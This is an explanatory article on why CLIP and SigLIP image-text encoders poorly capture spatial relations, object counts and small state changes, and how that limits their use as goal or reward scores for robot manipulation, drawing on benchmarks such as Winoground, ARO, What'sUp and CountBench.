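# Why CLIP-style image-text encoders miss spatial relations, counts and small state changes, and what this means for scoring robot manipulation goals

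## How a contrastive encoder scores a robot's goal

A contrastive image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers train the pair to give a picture and its own caption similar embeddings, and a picture and another picture's caption dissimilar ones. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, followed by Google DeepMind's SigLIP in 2023 and SigLIP 2 in 2025. Comparing two embeddings takes one line of arithmetic, so people use these encoders to search photo collections and to sort images into categories without labelling examples first. Chatbots that accept pictures also use them to process images.

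Since about 2022, robotics researchers have used the same comparison to judge whether a robot has reached its goal. They embed the camera image and a sentence such as "the drawer is open", then use the similarity as a goal score. The encoders are very good at recognising what a picture contains, but manipulation goals mostly concern how familiar things are arranged, such as whether the block is left of the bowl, whether three cups or four stand on the shelf, or whether the drawer has shut. This mismatch causes many of the method's problems.

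### From pixels to a single vector

In most current versions, the image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that begins by cutting the image into small squares. The standard training setup in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) uses images of 256 by 256 pixels and squares of 16 by 16, which gives 256 squares per image. The network computes a vector for each square, called its patch feature. At each layer, every patch feature takes in information from the others, so the vector for a square on the rim of the bowl may contain some information about the block beside it.

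Pooling then merges the 256 patch features into one vector, the image embedding. SigLIP 2 uses attention pooling, in which a small trained layer gives some patches more weight than others before combining them. A plain image-text comparison uses only this embedding to represent the image. The patch features remain available for other work, such as outlining objects or estimating depth, and Tschannen and colleagues added training losses specifically to improve them.

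The text side has a similar bottleneck. In the CLIP design described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the text encoder splits the lower-cased sentence into word pieces, runs them through a transformer, and keeps only the vector at the end-of-sentence marker. A linear map projects each encoder's output into a shared space, and a last step scales both vectors to length 1. The native score is the unmodified cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which equals their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

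The two encoders work separately until that final multiplication, so the model never compares the word "left" with the part of the image that shows which object is on the left. The score can reflect left and right only if both vectors already encode that information in compatible form.

### The training loss

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. For each batch the training procedure computes the cosine of every image with every caption and pushes the true pairs up and all the other combinations down. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write this loss as

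$$
-\frac{1}{2|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,\mathbf{x}_j\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}}\right)
$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{y}_i$ are the unit-length embeddings of image $i$ and its caption, and $t$ is a positive scaling factor learned during training. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$ from all the images. The loss is low when both are close to 1.

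Small differences in cosine are enough for training because the factor $t$ magnifies them. Radford and colleagues capped $t$ at 100. At that value, a caption whose cosine is 0.01 higher than another's gets $e^{1}$, or about 2.7, times its probability. If all 32,767 wrong captions in a batch had the same cosine, the right one would need a cosine a little over 0.10 higher to get half the probability. The loss also stays the same if every cosine in the batch rises by the same amount, so training gives no fixed meaning to a single cosine, and a cosine of 0.3 with "the drawer is open" does not mean that the drawer is 30% open.

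SigLIP replaces the choice among captions with a yes-or-no classification of each image-caption pair. In Zhai and colleagues' code, the loss for image $i$ and caption $j$ is $\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_j+b)}\right)$, where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset. This makes very large batches easier to process. SigLIP still computes the embeddings and their cosine in the same way. Both losses rest on the assumption that no other caption in the batch fits the image, which Zhai and colleagues concede is often imperfect.

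### Turning the cosine into a reward

In reinforcement learning a robot, or more often a simulation of one, tries out actions and receives a number after each step, the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour so that the total reward grows. Somebody has to supply the rule that produces the number. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, who used such rewards to train a simulated humanoid to kneel and do the splits, put the native score in that place:

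$$
R(o)=\mathbf{x}(o)\cdot\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}
$$

where $\mathbf{x}(o)$ is the embedding of the camera image $o$ and $\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}$ that of the goal sentence. The program embeds the sentence once and stores the result. During training it embeds the camera images in batches, takes the dot product of each with the stored vector, and hands the results to a standard learning algorithm as rewards. Changing the task means changing the sentence.

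The appeal is easiest to see from the alternatives. To reward the opening of a drawer by hand, an engineer writes a formula over quantities such as the distance from gripper to handle and the travel of the drawer, and then needs sensors or a simulator to supply them. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, point out that such detailed state estimates are hard to get outside a laboratory, and that learning algorithms tend to exploit hand-written rewards. Demonstrations avoid the formula, but somebody has to perform them. Learning a reward from human ratings takes a great many ratings. A pretrained encoder needs only a camera and a sentence, and it is fast: Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, report about 5 milliseconds a frame, against some 2 seconds for a pipeline that first has a model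 describe the image in words. (The "zero" in their title stands for the absence of hand-crafted rewards, although in their main training runs they added the score to hand-crafted rewards rather than replacing them.)

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) found that changing the text template for the goal could substantially alter how well the trained agent performed. It offers the plausible explanation that captions on the web describe what a picture shows, so a description of the successful state should work better than an instruction with a verb like "open". Zhang and colleagues likewise chose "The cabinet drawer is fully open" over a command. In another variant, *RoboCLIP* (2023) embeds the video of a whole attempt and gives one reward at the end.

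The goal can also be a picture, in which case the score is the cosine between two image embeddings. The most direct choice is a photograph of the finished task in the robot's own workspace, but Cui and colleagues note that somebody usually has to do the task to take it. They also tried pictures from the internet, hand drawings and sentences. In a simulated kitchen, they ranked recorded frames by their similarity to the goal and counted how many of the top 25 showed the task completed. With CLIP, averaged over six tasks such as opening a microwave or turning a knob, 90.8% of the top frames showed the completed task when the goal was a picture from the same scene, compared with 60.7% for internet pictures and 41.9% for drawings. For sentences, the figure was 9.8%, slightly below the 11.4% expected from random selection. One simulated kitchen is limited evidence, but the large gap suggests that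 the same image encoder can be much more useful with a picture as the goal than with a sentence.

Most of what a camera image shows never changes during a task: the table, the lighting, the robot's own arm. Several groups therefore try to remove the constant part. Cui and colleagues compare changes instead of states:

$$
\cos\left(\mathbf{x}_{\text{now}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{start}},\;\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}-\mathbf{y}_{\text{start}}\right)
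$$

which requires the user to describe or picture the starting state as well, say a closed microwave. Zhang and colleagues lower the score of frames that resemble the first one. Rocamonde and colleagues add a neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot", with embedding $\mathbf{y}_{\text{base}}$, and compute

$$
R_{\text{reg}}=1-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha P(\mathbf{x})+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}\right\|^2
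$$

where $P(\mathbf{x})$ is the point nearest to $\mathbf{x}$ on the line through $\mathbf{y}_{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{y}_{\text{goal}}$. With $\alpha=0$ this works out to the plain cosine again. With $\alpha=1$ only movement along the line from neutral to goal counts. Corrections like these can strip out clutter. They cannot restore a distinction that the embeddings never made, and if a half-open and a fully open drawer have nearly the same embedding, the difference between them will be mostly noise.

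### Naming, ranking and tracking progress

A goal score has to do more than one job, and success at one is little evidence of success at the others. The easiest job is recognizing which objects are present. For a picture of a block and a bowl, the caption "a block and a bowl" should score higher than "a cup and a plate". Contrastive encoders are very good at this. The largest SigLIP 2 model picks the right label for 85.0% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without any training on that test's labels. This skill is of limited use to a robot once the task has begun, because the block and the bowl are on the table in both the first frame and the last.

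*ARM-FM* (2025) used CLIP's cosine similarity as the reward in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles on a coloured grid. The goal sentence described, roughly, a red triangle that has opened a door and reached a green square. A full view of the grid contains all three objects from the start, so a reward for recognising them would not rise as the agent approached the goal. The agent made no progress on any of the puzzles tried. Weak spatial reasoning is one likely cause, but MiniGrid also looks nothing like a photograph, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

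Scoring a manipulation goal usually requires ranking two arrangements of the same objects. If the goal is "the block is in the bowl", a frame with the block inside the bowl must score higher than one with the block beside it. Cui and colleagues say their own method suits tasks in which success changes how something looks, but not goals defined by position.

Learning by trial and error also requires the score to rise steadily as the task progresses. A robot that has pulled the drawer a third of the way out should score higher than one that has not touched it. A score can peak in the right place without rising steadily toward it. When Rocamonde and colleagues plotted CLIP's reward for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must climb a hill, the reward peaked roughly at the summit but was poorly shaped on the way up. Its shape improved when they drew the hill with realistic textures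 and applied their correction, and they could train an agent to reach the top only with the textures.

Zhang and colleagues tested this property on frames from successful simulated attempts at known stages, typically 0, 33, 66 and 100% complete, by checking whether the score rose from each stage to the next. With their penalty for resembling the first frame, CLIP's score rose in 72% of these steps, so it failed to rise in more than a quarter of the steps towards the goal. The best captioning pipeline's score rose in 67%. If the six episodes they mention are the whole set, with four frames in each, the test had 18 steps, and the two methods differed by only one step.

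### How researchers test what the score separates

Researchers test whether an encoder registers how objects are arranged by pairing the right caption with a hard negative, a wrong caption that differs only in the detail under test. For a photograph of a block to the left of a bowl, the right caption is "the block is left of the bowl" and the hard negative is "the bowl is left of the block". Both contain the same words, so recognising the objects isn't enough to choose between them. For *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues used annotated photographs to build 23,937 such cases covering 48 relations, and cropped each image to the two objects concerned.

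Accuracy on these tests has to be compared with chance, the accuracy of blind guessing. Chance is 50% when the choice is between the block caption and its swapped version, and 20% when it is between one right caption and four scrambled versions of it. The tests count only which caption scores highest, so an encoder passes even if the right block-and-bowl caption's cosine similarity is only 0.001 higher. In a robot's camera feed, a passing shadow might change the score by more than that.

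Binding means attaching a property or a role to the right object. An encoder that binds colours scores a picture of a red block and a blue bowl clearly higher with "red block and blue bowl" than with "blue block and red bowl". An encoder that scores the two captions about equally shows bag-of-words behaviour, meaning it treats the caption as a loose collection of red, blue, block and bowl. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) defines the two behaviours by this comparison, with cosine similarity as the score.

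A low score on such a test could mean that the image embedding lacks the information or that the caption fails to pick it up. A linear probe helps distinguish the two. Researchers freeze the encoder, collect embeddings of many pictures, and train a simple classifier on them to answer one question, such as what colour a block is when a bowl of another colour stands next to it. The classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The native score is calculated the same way, except that its weights are the numbers in the caption's embedding instead of weights fitted to the question.

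Caption matching and probing can give very different results. On computer-drawn scenes of coloured shapes, Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP chose the caption that paired colours and shapes correctly 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes trained on the image embeddings predicted the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy, where guessing among eight colours gives about 12%, even for combinations of colour and shape absent from the probes' training examples. But a probe needs labelled pictures for every question it answers, and goal sentences appealed to roboticists largely because they needed none.

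## Tests of spatial relations and word order

### The same words in two orders

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested twelve image-text models, including CLIP, on 400 puzzles written by four annotators with access to Getty Images' photo library. Each puzzle has two photographs and two captions that use exactly the same words in a different order. In one puzzle, the first photograph shows some plants surrounding a lightbulb, and the second shows a lightbulb surrounding some plants.

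A puzzle counts toward a model's text score if the model rates the right caption higher for each of the two photographs. It counts toward the image score if the model rates the right photograph higher for each of the two captions, and toward the group score if both conditions hold. Guessing gives 25% on the text and image scores, because each requires two correct choices between two options. It gives about 17% on the group score, where both right pairings must outscore both wrong ones. CLIP and the other models often scored close to these levels or below them, while the crowd workers whom Thrush and colleagues hired scored high on all three.

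A robot that has to put the block left of the bowl faces something closer to the image score than to the text score, because its goal sentence stays the same and only the camera image changes. A little algebra shows why this matters. Number the photographs 0 and 1, and the captions to match. It is always possible to split the four similarities $s_{ij}$ between photograph $i$ and caption $j$ as follows:

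$$
s_{ij}=a_i+b_j+d\,\delta_{ij}
$$

Here $a_i$ is the part of the score that depends only on photograph $i$, $b_j$ is the part that depends only on caption $j$, and $d$ is the bonus for a correct match ($\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise). A model gets the text score when $d>|b_0-b_1|$ and the image score when $d>|a_0-a_1|$. With a single goal sentence, $b$ is constant and does no harm. But $a$ varies from frame to frame with the light or the position of the robot's arm, and the bonus for having the block on the correct side has to be larger than that variation.

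Failing Winoground does not by itself show that an encoder will fail on the block and the bowl. The 400 puzzles cover 70 kinds of swap, and some depend on idiom or wordplay, such as a caption that describes a zebra by the first and last letters of its name. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that 19.5% of the puzzles need complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual wording, some of it close to ungrammatical. Only 31 puzzles use two photographs from the same series, with similar backgrounds and lighting, as images from a robot's fixed camera would have.

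### Relation by relation

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a test large enough to score each relation separately. The test, which supplies the swapped-noun captions already described, is part of their ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark. CLIP averaged 56% on the spatial relations, where guessing gives 50%. That average gives every relation equal weight, so "beneath", with 10 cases and a score of 80%, counts as much as "to the left of", with 7,741 cases. If every case is weighted equally instead, CLIP's accuracy is about 50%.

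The table gives the percent correct for the relations that matter most on a tabletop. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained further with reordered captions as hard negatives. X-VLM is a different kind of model that compares the words with the image directly and learned from labelled image regions.

| Relation | Cases | CLIP | NegCLIP | X-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 52 |
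| to the right of | 7,741 | 49 | 50 | 52 |
| on | 1,684 | 52 | 86 | 86 |
| under | 132 | 64 | 43 | 86 |
| above | 269 | 48 | 60 | 80 |
| below | 209 | 56 | 46 | 74 |
| in front of | 588 | 54 | 75 | 66 |
| behind | 574 | 56 | 29 | 82 |

CLIP scores so close to 50% on most relations that its results hardly show which ones are harder. The clearest exception is its 64% on "under", which is based on only 132 cases. The differences are clearer in the other two models, which both score much higher than CLIP on "on" but stay near chance on left and right. Given a frame with the block left of the bowl, all three models would do about as well as guessing when choosing between "the block is to the left of the bowl" and its swapped version.

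NegCLIP's gains also may not show that it learned spatial relations. If a lamp is above a table, the table is below the lamp, so a model that had learned to judge relative height should improve on both words. NegCLIP improved on "above" and "in front of" but got worse on "below" and "behind". A tendency to score captions higher when they name a certain kind of object first could produce this pattern.

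ARO also tests word order in general, using one proper caption and four scrambled versions of it. For "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair", one of the scrambled versions begins "green ball with a remarkable chair". Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the models showed little or no preference for the well-formed sentence. They also shuffled all the words in every caption of a standard collection of 5,000 photographs and had CLIP match captions to pictures. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the pictures before the shuffle and 34.1% after it, so it makes some use of word order but kept most of its accuracy without it.

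### When the caption gives the answer away

A text-only model can largely solve ARO's relation test, according to *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues, 2025). One of ARO's wrong captions, for example, is "the grass is eating the horse", which a person or a language model can reject without the photograph. Text-only models can also largely solve VALSE. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) reports that the 2018 language model GPT-1 scored 27 points above chance on VALSE's spatial questions without any images.

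This objection makes high scores suspect. A caption is more likely to describe a person on a bench than a bench on a person, so part of the 86% that NegCLIP and X-VLM scored on "on" may come from the wording alone. The objection doesn't explain CLIP's low scores, since CLIP had the same clues available and didn't benefit from them. It also mostly doesn't apply to left and right, because "the bowl is left of the block" is as ordinary a sentence as "the block is left of the bowl". This may be one reason why no model in the table did well on those rows.

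Hsieh and colleagues responded in 2023 with a benchmark called SugarCrepe. According to *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes SugarCrepe's wrong captions so that they read naturally, people check them, and a filter then removes patterns that a text-only model could exploit. Wrong relations were still harder for models to spot than wrong objects or attributes, so odd phrasing cannot fully explain the trouble with relations. SugarCrepe pairs each image with only one wrong caption, and Gandhi and colleagues cite work from 2025 which found that this makes results unstable and understates how often models fail.

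A second remedy is to photograph both arrangements. If one picture shows the mug on the table and another shows it under the table, each caption matches only one picture, so a model that judges by the wording alone has no advantage.

### The same two objects, rearranged

Kamath and colleagues took this route with What'sUp, a set of 820 photographs shot from a tripod, in which they moved the objects and changed little else. In 408 of them, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. The other 412 show two household objects on a black tabletop, one in front of, behind, left of or right of the other. These are closer to the block and the bowl than anything in Winoground or ARO. The model is given one photograph and has to pick from four captions that differ only in the preposition, so guessing gives 25%.

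The smaller of two CLIP models picked the right caption for 31.0% of the photographs, the larger one for 26.1%, and NegCLIP for 34.4%. BLIP-VQA, which had extra training in answering questions about pictures, scored highest of the 18 models at 47.8%. People answered correctly on every item in a sample of 100.

Kamath and colleagues then counted how often a model was right on both photographs of an opposing pair, such as left and right. Random guessing would get both right 6.3% of the time. On the tabletop photographs, the smaller CLIP model scored 1.0% and the larger one 2.0%. Scores so far below chance suggest that a model is choosing the same caption for both photographs. When Kamath and colleagues examined the errors, they found that some models answered with the same one or two prepositions throughout, which means that $b$ outweighed $d$ in the formula above.

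One attempted correction for the models' bias toward certain captions subtracts each caption's average similarity to a large set of unrelated photographs. On the furniture photographs, this raised the smaller model's pair score from 0.5% to 8.7%, just above chance, while its overall accuracy fell from 31.0% to 30.0%. Removing the bias therefore revealed little ability to distinguish spatial relations. The correction also wouldn't help a robot with a single goal sentence, because it subtracts the same number from every frame's score.

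The four-caption format does not explain CLIP's low scores on prepositions. Kamath and colleagues edited photographs of 25 objects so that each appeared in red, yellow, green and blue, and offered four captions that differed only in the colour. Four CLIP-type models, including NegCLIP, chose the correct caption every time. The same four models averaged 31% on prepositions.

CLIP also has difficulty with captions that mention only one object. Kamath and colleagues drew two further tests from existing photo collections, and both include captions that place a single object at the left, right, top or bottom of the image. The smaller CLIP model scored 43.7% and 46.5% on these, where guessing gives 50%. A simpler goal such as "the block is on the left" would therefore probably not make the score reliable.

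Rewording the captions improved accuracy in one case. Two CLIP models trained on public web data averaged 52% when they had to decide which of two objects was behind the other. They averaged 67% when the captions used "in the background" instead, a phrase far more common in web captions. The models had evidently captured some information about depth, which the more common phrase drew on better. Kamath and colleagues found no similar substitute for "left of". Anyone writing a goal with "left of" also has to decide whose left it means. What'sUp uses the camera's viewpoint, so left and right are reversed for an operator on the far side of the table.

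### Newer encoders

SigLIP 2 scored about the same as CLIP on spatial relations. Hoehing and colleagues tested both encoders in 2025 on 482 new photographs of everyday scenes in Europe and the United States. They arranged the photographs in pairs, with two captions for each pair, and scored the encoders by Winoground's rules. One pair of captions reads "A chair to the left of a table" and "A table to the left of a chair". The scores are percentages.

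| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 17 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| SigLIP 2 (base) | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| SigLIP 2 (large) | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| People | 97 | 98 | 95 |

The image score is the most relevant one for robots. If the large SigLIP 2 model got both sentences backwards about as often as it got both right, in 7% of the pairs, then it scored the same photograph higher under both sentences in the remaining 86%. In those cases, a robot using this score would prefer the same frame whether it was told to put the block left or right of the bowl. Results with a fixed camera could be better, because less changes between frames than between two photographs taken by hand. But many of the left-right pairs in this test are a photograph and its mirror image, and NegCLIP, one of only two contrastive encoders with a separate result for horizontal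 position, passed none of those pairs on the group score.

The contrastive encoders scored too low here to show whether left-right is harder than up-down. NegCLIP's group score was 0% on horizontal position and 2% on vertical. OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o, answering without written reasoning, scored 8% on horizontal position and 40% on vertical, on photographs where the captions alone don't reveal the answer. Together with X-VLM's results on ARO, these scores show that left and right are the hardest of these relations for models that can handle any of them. The difference matters little in practice for plain CLIP, which also scored close to chance on "on" and "above".

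Newer text encoders have not made word order matter much more. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 search queries against about a million video frames with seven CLIP-type models, one of which uses the language model Llama 3 to encode the text. Shuffling a list of keywords changed the results less than reducing the query to its nouns or keywords did. They did not shuffle complete sentences, so their evidence on word order is weaker than ARO's. They also found that a full stop at the end of a query could change which frames ranked highest, and a goal score that changes with punctuation needs careful handling.

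Gandhi and colleagues published the broadest recent comparison in September 2026. They started from 5,000 photographs for which human annotators had already listed the objects, attributes and relations, and had a language model turn parts of those lists into captions of increasing length. Each wrong caption replaces one element, so that a sofa becomes a chair, or "in" becomes another relation. For a caption with two objects and one relation, such as "the block is left of the bowl", the model must therefore pick the correct caption over three wrong ones, and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. They also tested the elements one by one, each against its own wrong version, and counted a success only if the model got all three right, which lowers the success rate from guessing to 12.5%.

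Qwen3-VL-Embedding, which has 8 billion parameters, is an example of the embedding models that developers now build on top of language models. PE-CLIP is another recent contrastive encoder, OpenCLIP is a large public reimplementation of CLIP, and CE-CLIP, like NegCLIP, was trained with hard negatives. The last column gives scores on captions of the same length that contain objects and attributes but no relation. All scores are percentages.

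| Model | Relation caption, whole | Relation caption, in pieces | Attribute caption, whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 28.8 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 18.9 | 33.7 | 41.3 |
| PE-CLIP | 34.7 | 36.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 33.1 | 45.4 | 34.7 |
| NegCLIP | 41.5 | 46.2 | 50.4 |
| CE-CLIP | 49.9 | 38.5 | 58.0 |

Every model did worse when the caption contained a relation, and SigLIP 2 fell below chance. The language-model-based encoder did better than SigLIP 2 on relations, but it chose the correct caption only 33.1% of the time. Most of the models also did better with the pieces than with the whole sentence, although the pieces are harder to get right by guessing. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of judging several things jointly. They stress that this explains only part of the failure, since the scores on the pieces are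 also poor.

The test itself may cause some of the errors. The annotators did not record everything that is true of each photograph, so a replacement relation can be missing from the annotations and still fit the picture. The test also never swaps two objects, and it does not report left and right separately from other relations. It compares several captions with one image, whereas a robot scoring a goal compares several images with one caption. The test is therefore indirect evidence about the block and the bowl, and the photograph pairs of Hoehing and colleagues are closer to that case.

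Gandhi and colleagues also estimated how accuracy changes with each relation added to a caption, using a test in which the four wrong captions changed only relations. Among captions without attributes, each added relation lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points for OpenCLIP, 1.3 for SigLIP 2 and 1.9 for the Qwen model, though the last two estimates were not statistically significant. NegCLIP, which starts from a higher accuracy, lost 6.8 points per relation. Adding objects caused no such drop and slightly raised accuracy in some models. On this evidence, naming more of the objects on the table is fairly safe, but a goal that combines two relations, such as "the block is left of the bowl and behind the cup", is likely to get a less reliable score than either half would alone.

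## Tests of counting

A contrastive encoder produces only similarities, so researchers can't ask it how many cups are on a shelf. Instead, they score one photograph against several captions that differ only in the number word, such as "two cups on a shelf" and "three cups on a shelf". They treat the number in the highest-scoring caption as the encoder's answer, as with the preposition in What'sUp.

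### CountBench and the counting loss

*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, Ephrat et al., 2023) introduced CountBench, a benchmark of 540 web images, 60 for each number from two to ten. For each image, the model must choose between the original caption, such as one about three chihuahuas running on a beach, and eight copies with different number words. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The smaller CLIP model chose the right number for 31.7% of the images, and BASIC-S, another contrastive encoder, for 18.0%.

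CLIP's answers were off by 1.53 on average, with correct answers counted as zero. Random guessing would be off by 2.96 on average, and always answering "six" would be off by 2.22. CLIP therefore captures rough quantity but often misses the exact number. It can also match a printed digit instead of the number of objects. When asked for nine hearts, it retrieved a picture of eleven hearts with the digit 9 printed on it. Numbered bins in a robot's workspace could cause the same error.

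Paiss and colleagues then trained the encoders further. From a large web collection they kept the pairs whose caption contained a number word from "two" to "ten" and in which an object detector found exactly that many of the most common object. This left roughly 200,000 pairs, with the high numbers scarce because, as *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) also notes, caption writers rarely give exact counts above a few. For each pair they made a hard negative by swapping in a wrong number word, and they added a term to the usual loss:

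$$
L=L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{count}},\qquad
L_{\text{count}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_k\cdot\mathbf{y}_k}}{e^{\mathbf{x}_k\cdot\mathbf{y}_k}+e^{\mathbf{x}_k\cdot\mathbf{y}'_k}}
$$

Here $N$ is the number of counting pairs in the batch, $\mathbf{x}_k$ is the embedding of image $k$, $\mathbf{y}_k$ is that of its true caption and $\mathbf{y}'_k$ is that of the caption with the wrong number. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Recognising the dogs in a picture of five dogs does not lower the new term, since both captions mention dogs. The formula also lacks the scaling factor $t$ of the ordinary loss. If the embeddings have length 1, raising the true caption's cosine similarity to 0.1 above the wrong one's lowers the term only from 0.69 to 0.64, so the term keeps pushing the two captions apart long after the true one scores higher.

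The table shows the percentage of CountBench images for which each version chose the right number.

| Training | CLIP | BASIC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7 | 18.0 |
| More general web pairs | 32.9 | 22.8 |
| Checked counting pairs, no counting loss | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| Counting loss, number captions not checked | 49.8 | 28.7 |
| Counting loss, checked counting pairs | 75.9 | 69.0 |

Clean data and the new loss each helped CLIP somewhat, but most of the gain came from using them together. Training with both barely reduced general recognition. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 65.0% after the same amount of training on general pairs alone.

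CountBench probably overstates how well the retrained models count, because its images came from a separate collection but passed through the same automatic filter as the training images. Many of the pictures with high counts are also flat arrangements of icons or products, which look little like a workshop table. A robot needs to compare several images against one caption, but Paiss and colleagues give only examples of this comparison. When they searched for "a photo of six dogs" and similar phrases, the original CLIP returned pictures with more or less arbitrary numbers of animals for anything above three, and often the same pictures for several different numbers. The retrained model mostly returned the right count, but the pictures had no labels, so its accuracy could not be computed.

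A small-scale reproduction did not get close to these gains. Mestha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *[Re] Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, searched 2 million images and found about 2,000 usable counting pairs, with fewer than 20 for each number from seven to ten. Their training batches held five images, including one counting image, compared with 32,768 images in the original. Before training, CLIP scored 27.5% on their copy of CountBench. Training with the original loss lowered the score, which peaked at 25.9% and ended at 22.6%. They then changed the loss to compare the true caption with captions giving each of the eight wrong numbers, and gave rare numbers more weight. The best version peaked at 28.9%, about seven more correct images than before training, then fell to 26.3%.

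That difference is too small to count as an improvement, particularly since it comes from the best of eleven configurations. It does not refute the original result either, because these runs used a hundredth of the counting data and tiny batches. At least 30 of the benchmark's 540 images had disappeared from the web by 2024, and company policy kept the original team from sharing its copies.

### Where the number gets lost

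Three things could go wrong when CLIP scores a picture of three blocks. The image embedding may not contain the number, the text embeddings of "two blocks" and "three blocks" may be nearly the same, or both may carry the number in ways that do not line up. The formula used for Winoground helps to separate them. Take two pictures that differ only in showing two or three blocks, with embeddings $\mathbf{x}_2$ and $\mathbf{x}_3$, and the captions $\mathbf{y}_2$ and $\mathbf{y}_3$. The bonus $d$ for a correct match is then

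$$
2d=(\mathbf{x}_3-\mathbf{x}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{y}_3-\mathbf{y}_2)=\|\mathbf{x}_3-\mathbf{x}_2\|\;\|\mathbf{y}_3-\mathbf{y}_2\|\cos\theta
$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the step from two to three in the images and the same step in the captions. The bonus vanishes if either step has no length or if the two steps are at right angles.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can CLIP Count Stars?*, examined images and text separately in nine CLIP models. For text, they embedded 25 quantity words, from zero to a hundred. Words for neighbouring numbers, such as "two" and "three", had very similar embeddings, and words for distant numbers were further apart. They also compared each word with "fewer" and "more". The similarities fluctuated instead of rising or falling steadily with the number, and "zero" was closest to both.

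The comparison with "fewer" and "more" has little bearing on goal scoring, which requires "three" to differ from "two" in a direction that the images share but never requires the encoder to put numbers in order. The same applies to a newer result. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) embedded the sentence "The number is n" for every number from 1 to 100 and checked whether the main axis of variation put them in order. CLIP's text encoder reached a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect order, while the language models inside the four best counters tested averaged 0.92. The numbers might also be ordered along some other axis, which this test would miss.

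*Can CLIP Count Stars?* tested CLIP's image encoder on drawings with different numbers of randomly placed circles. The paper concludes from the closeness of their embeddings that CLIP has trouble telling the drawings apart by quantity. But the embeddings should be close anyway, because drawings of circles on a plain background are alike in nearly every respect. The small differences between them could still vary reliably with the number of circles, and a linear probe would detect that.

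Probes can recover quantity from the image embeddings, at least coarsely. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, fitted a single direction in the frozen embeddings of crowd photographs and ranked new photographs along it. For the smaller CLIP model, the rank correlation with the true head count was between 0.75 and 0.87 on three collections. The same procedure on untrained encoders averaged between 0.12 and 0.22. However, these crowds range from nine people to more than 12,000, and a dense crowd has a different texture from a sparse one, so the result does not show that the embedding distinguishes two blocks from three.

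To test exact counts more closely, Fu and colleagues drew 10,800 pictures of apples, butterflies, human figures or dots, using twelve different counts from 1 to 100. CLIP chose the right count 20.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing. Linear classifiers trained on features from inside the image encoders could separate the counts, whether the model itself counted well or poorly. This suggests that the image features contain more information about number than the models use when matching images to captions.

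The classifiers in this experiment learned from pictures of equal-sized dots, in which eleven dots cover eleven times the area of one, so they may have relied on the amount of colour rather than the number of dots. Another of the tests makes this kind of shortcut plausible. When the objects shrank as their number grew, keeping the total area fixed, the average accuracy of the three weakest models, including CLIP, rose from 20.2% to 32.2%. These models apparently used the size of the objects as a clue to their number, a clue that is missing when a robot adds another wooden block, because the blocks stay the same size.

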